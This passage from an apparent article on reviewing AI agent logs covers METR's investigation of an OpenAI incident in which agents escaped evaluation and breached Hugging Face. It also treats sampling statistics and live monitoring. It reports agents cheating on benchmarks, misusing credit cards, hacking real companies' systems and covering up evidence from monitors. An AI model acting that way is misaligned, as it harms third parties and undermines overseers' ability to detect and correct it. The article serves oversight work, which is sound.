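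The investigation's scope also excluded three questions that METR considers important. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The three questions, all part of its proposal, were whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

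Another objection is that OpenAI had some control over the text. It could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty, although the researchers' private report had over a hundred. METR replies that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about wording. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader can't see what those decisions were.

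Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, argues that confidentiality is no excuse, because inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property. OpenAI says the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company will use what it learned to better support future investigations.

The investigators depended on models partly because their visits were short. Greenblatt jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk described the model's analysis as very credulous. METR defends using the model on the grounds that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without it. That is surely right, but OpenAI set the time limit. Cotra said that the team's view changed greatly over the six days, and that it understood how the agents had organised themselves only on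 the last day. Another day would probably have changed the team's view further.

The model that read the transcripts was also one of the models under investigation, which created a conflict of interest. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but doubts that it would have noticed a lie. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts.

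### Queries, model readers and people

A review of this size needs fixed queries, language models and human reviewers. Anyone can rerun a fixed query, such as a search for every `migrate` command, and get the same results. But a query finds only what its author thought to look for, which is why OpenAI's first selection missed most of the activity. A language model can look for things with no fixed wording, such as an agent finding reasons not to follow a rule. People are slow, but METR found their judgement much better.

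Models did poorly in early tests of reviewing logs. On TRAIL, a 2025 test set for finding and classifying errors in records of agent runs, the best model scored about 11%. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

The Hugging Face case is more recent, though it was not a controlled test. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a particular message and asked where an agent had written it, the model found the exact action in very long transcripts in 93 of 100 cases. When they asked it what was important or whether an agent had been deceptive, it was often wrong. A reviewer should therefore break a broad question into narrow ones where possible. For example, "List every command that changed a table the user had mentioned" is a better request to give a model than "Did the agent behave well?", and a person can check the resulting list.

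A reviewer can also estimate how many violations a reader misses. For the migration, the engineer could insert a forbidden command into each of 20 old logs and count how many the reader finds. If it finds 18, it probably misses about a tenth of violations of that kind, although real ones may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means working out which agent, and which of its steps, caused a run to fail. Wang and colleagues survey several approaches. Some methods narrow the search first, for example by proposing possible faults and checking each against the record. Others use more than one run. FAMAS repeats a task many times and scores each agent and action by how suspicious it looks across the runs. An action that appears often in failed runs and rarely in successful ones is suspicious, but it might be a symptom of the fault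 rather than its source.

DoVer tests a suspected cause directly by changing the message, instruction or plan in question, rerunning everything after that point and checking whether the result changes. Wang and colleagues point out that patterns across runs can make an explanation plausible, while a controlled rerun examines the effect of the proposed cause.

A rerun may still not reveal a single cause. In the migration, either a better summary or a more limited database account would probably have prevented the damage. If the review method requires one decisive step, the reviewer has to choose between them based on what they want to fix. Limiting the account is probably the better choice because it would also protect the table from later faulty summaries.

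### What the logs of benchmark runs reveal

Benchmarks are a good place to practise log review because the same tasks run many times and each run has a score that reviewers can compare with the log. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project, collected 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks and used language models to help inspect the logs. The inspection found behaviour that scores alone would not have shown. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

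Logs can also reveal faults in the benchmark. ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks. If the tasks are spread evenly over the programs, an agent that doesn't cheat could score at most 60–70%, and a higher score would be a reason to read the transcripts. Scores alone would not reveal the impossible tasks, because an agent gets zero whether it fails an impossible task or an easy one.

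After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that a miscommunication had left agents able to reach the open internet in 141,006 runs, and that in three of those runs they broke into real companies' systems. In one of the three, the agent stopped after identifying its target as real. Nobody noticed any of this at the time. The records were available, but apparently nobody had searched them for such incidents.

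### What a random sample misses

Reviewers who read transcripts at random will usually miss a rare violation. If one transcript out of 500 contains a violation, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

When the pile is much larger than the sample, the calculation is slightly different. If a share *p* of transcripts contains a violation, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is

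1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share with a violation | Chance that 50 transcripts include one | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 10% | 1,497 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1% | about 15,000 |

A random sample of 50 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 1 in 940 chance of including any of Anthropic's three. Reviewers would have had to read about 89,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

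A reviewer who finds no violations in a sample of 50 transcripts can be 95% confident only that the true share of runs with violations is below about 6%. For illustration, a company with 1,000 runs a day could still have nearly 60 runs with violations daily.

Random samples are much better for common behaviour. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point taken on work that started with one particular coordinating agent. The true share could be from about 15% to 49%, but even at the low end, this agent had a great deal of influence.

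Someone or something has to read every transcript to find rare violations. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 500 transcripts contains a violation, and that a model reads them all, catching 90% of violations and wrongly flagging 2% of clean transcripts. It would flag about 11. A person who read those carefully would have a 90% chance of finding the violation, compared with 10% from reading a random 50. Reading a few of the unflagged transcripts is still worthwhile, because that is the only way to discover a kind of violation that nobody told the model about.

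### Later review and live monitoring

Reviewing logs after an incident can't undo the harm. OpenAI's staff found clues in the company's logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Hugging Face had shut the agents out five days earlier. People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

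The agents' board was active from the evening of 8 July and the breach began early on 11 July, so a monitor would have had some time to act. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

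OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the company made it after it knew what had happened. It is easy to build a monitor that catches a known incident, but harder to tell how often it will raise false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 runs a day with 360 steps each, and its monitor checks every step. If the monitor is wrong about only one harmless step in a thousand, it will still raise about 360 false alarms a day, and staff would soon start to ignore it.

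People also have to act on correct alarms. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. In May, each one may have looked like an ordinary case of a model cheating on a test.

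A reviewer has the advantage of knowing the outcome. At 11:26:40, a monitor of the migration sees a `migrate` command much like the dozens before it and has no reason to object unless it has kept the user's rule. Two days later, the engineer knows which table matters and can go straight to it.

In Wang and colleagues' survey, none of the 16 methods for diagnosing failures can work on a run in progress, while four of the nine for detecting unusual behaviour can. Diagnosis usually starts from a known failure, and there may not be one yet during the run.

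Agents can also target the tools that monitor them. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who reads a stored log has similar concerns, but has time to compare it with other records.

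A team can test a monitor on old logs before turning it on. After reviewing the migration, the engineer could write a check that stops any command on a table the user has put off limits, then run it over the past month's logs. If it would have stopped the command on `invoices` and three harmless ones, the team can turn it on. If it would have stopped 300 harmless ones, because users often mention tables without forbidding anything, the engineer has to improve it first.
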